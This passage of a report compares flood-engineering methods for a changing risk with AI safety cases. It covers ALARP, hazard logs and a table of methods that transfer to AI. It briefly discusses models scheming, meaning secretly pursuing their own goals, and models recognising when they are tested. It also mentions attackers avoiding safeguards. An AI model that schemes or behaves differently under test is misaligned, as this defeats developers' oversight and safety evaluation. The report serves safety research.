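Flood engineers have been slow to adopt the newer methods. Most civil engineering applications assumed a stationary climate until recently, according to ASCE's *Climate Adaptation Engineering Bulletin 2* (2025). *Useable information for climate resilient design* (Webber, Rounce and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many countries, including the United States, the rainfall figures used to design storm drains still come without estimates or guidance for climate change. Uzbekistan's drainage standard uses rainfall records from before 1990, according to Aralov (2026). Repeated flooding already affects more than 20 US Air Force bases, yet *Non-stationary precipitation design standards for stormwater infrastructure modernization at USAF installations* (2025) says few engineers use climate-informed analysis.

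*Incorporating climate change in flood estimation guidance* is more positive, finding that many jurisdictions now include climate change in their guidance. Both accounts can be true because engineers can, for example, apply England's percentage allowances to an estimate from a constant-rate model, which adds a margin without replacing the old method.

*Water infrastructure engineers confront an uncertain changing climate* (Jones, Collar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed engineers and scientists in the United States. The 37 who replied said they were changing their practice, for example by designing for heavier storms, though people who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply. They also described obstacles that AI reviewers may face. Local governments were short of money, published data was often years old, and engineers worried about liability if they departed from codes that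 were "generally static and backward-looking". Houston raised its minimum floor height for new housing to two feet above the 500-year flood level only after Hurricane Harvey.

Engineers also lack an agreed replacement. *Design considerations for riverine floods in a changing climate* (François, Schlef and colleagues, 2019) found no consensus on how to estimate design floods under climate change, and warned of expensive over-design and dangerous under-design. In England, the Flood and Coastal Erosion Risk Management Research Programme's *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* found that a nonstationary analysis can make little difference to design flows in general but a large difference in individual cases, where it usually raises the present-day estimate.

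None of these works shows that nonstationary design has reduced failures or costs. The survey lists changes in design without measuring their results, and the savings that Shetty and Ghosh describe for substations are projections. The test on 1,250 American flood records compared predictions, not how structures performed.

Good evidence on whether the new methods work would take a long time to collect. Suppose engineers build 20 levees by the old method, each with a 2% yearly risk of a flood over the top, and 20 by a new method that halves that risk. Over ten years, they should expect four floods in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI reviewer who borrows the new methods therefore can't cite a record of success, though the missing evidence doesn't show that the methods fail.

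### The dispute over importing safety engineering

Researchers also disagree about how much AI developers can borrow from safety-critical industries in general. Feakins and colleagues want developers to borrow much more. They object to safety cases based on pre-release tests that found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduce dangers throughout development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. They recommend hazard logs, which track each danger and the steps taken against it, and the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

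ALARP could change the decision about the agent, whose six-month risk of 0.96% is just within the 1% limit. Suppose a severe incident would cost $100 million, and a new monitor costing $200,000 would halve the risk. ALARP would require the monitor even though the agent already meets the limit, because the monitor would prevent $480,000 of expected damage.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also favours borrowing, arguing that AI research neglects what past disasters taught about designing whole systems, and that accidents come more from how a system is organised than from random failures. Touzet and colleagues compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and find that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved, because developers can't yet give such guarantees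 for AI.

Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, think traditional safety-case logic is not enough on its own for AI. It works best when a system's specifications are fixed and the ways it can fail are known, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Developers also often judge a system by comparing it with people or older software that nobody certified. Lee and colleagues keep the basic structure of claims, arguments and evidence, but want developers to update the case continually.

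*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) expresses doubt that other fields have dealt with anything of AI's scope and complexity, and notes that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. It still describes some of those fields' practices as valuable, such as the deadlines for reporting outbreaks and the shared scale for classifying nuclear incidents.

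The two camps are fairly close. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods may not work for AI, and both they and Lee and colleagues want safety cases to continue after release. They differ more over evidence from design. Lee and colleagues see safety arguments moving towards how a system behaves, while Feakins and colleagues think good behaviour in tests is not enough. Models may recognise when they are being tested, which supports Feakins and colleagues. But for AI, even evidence about design tends to depend on tests. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1% in tests.

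*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates three kinds of problem: those that lack a scientific answer, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to apply what people already agree on. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's case suffered from both missing science and poor application. The poor application was that the case didn't make clear which decision it supported, a flaw a developer could correct now. The missing science concerned its argument that the model lacked a dangerous ability because of how it behaved in particular tasks. Nobody yet knows how to make that inference reliable.

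Developers can therefore adopt many of the procedures immediately, but should be much more careful with the numerical methods.

### Which methods transfer

| Verdict | Flood-engineering method | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Adding up a changing risk between two dates, as in the design life level | The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the risk change |
| Transfers | A warning level set below the limit, as in Dutch law | The gap still has to cover the lead time, which depends on how fast the risk grows |
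| Transfers | Independent reviews that go back to the original evidence | AI tests can contain old errors too |
| Transfers | Keeping a gauge in one place | Repeating an unchanged test measures change, as long as the developer also runs newer tests |
| Needs changing | A constant rate refitted to recent data | Start again with each model version, and refit every few weeks or months |
| Needs changing | A rate tied to a measured cause | Choose causes the developer can cap, such as the number of copies |
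| Needs changing | Climate scenarios and allowances | Include the developer's own plans, and let an outsider choose the scenarios |
| Needs changing | Freeboard and other safety margins | Allow for growth until a new safeguard is in force, and don't count on a margin to cover a model that recognises tests |
| Needs changing | Extreme-value forecasts | Use them for more queries of the same kind, not for new attacks or tools |
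| Needs changing | Tracking indicators between reviews | Add newly invented staged attacks, because attackers can avoid the safeguards that produce the counts |
| Needs changing | Adaptive pathways, and defences that engineers can raise later | Use them for hosted models; with open weights, the protection has to be in place before release |
| Does not transfer | Return periods | A changing risk has no single return period, and the rival definitions give different answers |
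| Does not transfer | Trend lines extended for decades | AI records are short, and trends have broken within months |
| Does not transfer | Routine reviews every five or ten years | A risk that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year |
| Does not transfer | Treating failures as independent | Copies and monitors share flaws, so developers must measure how often they fail together |
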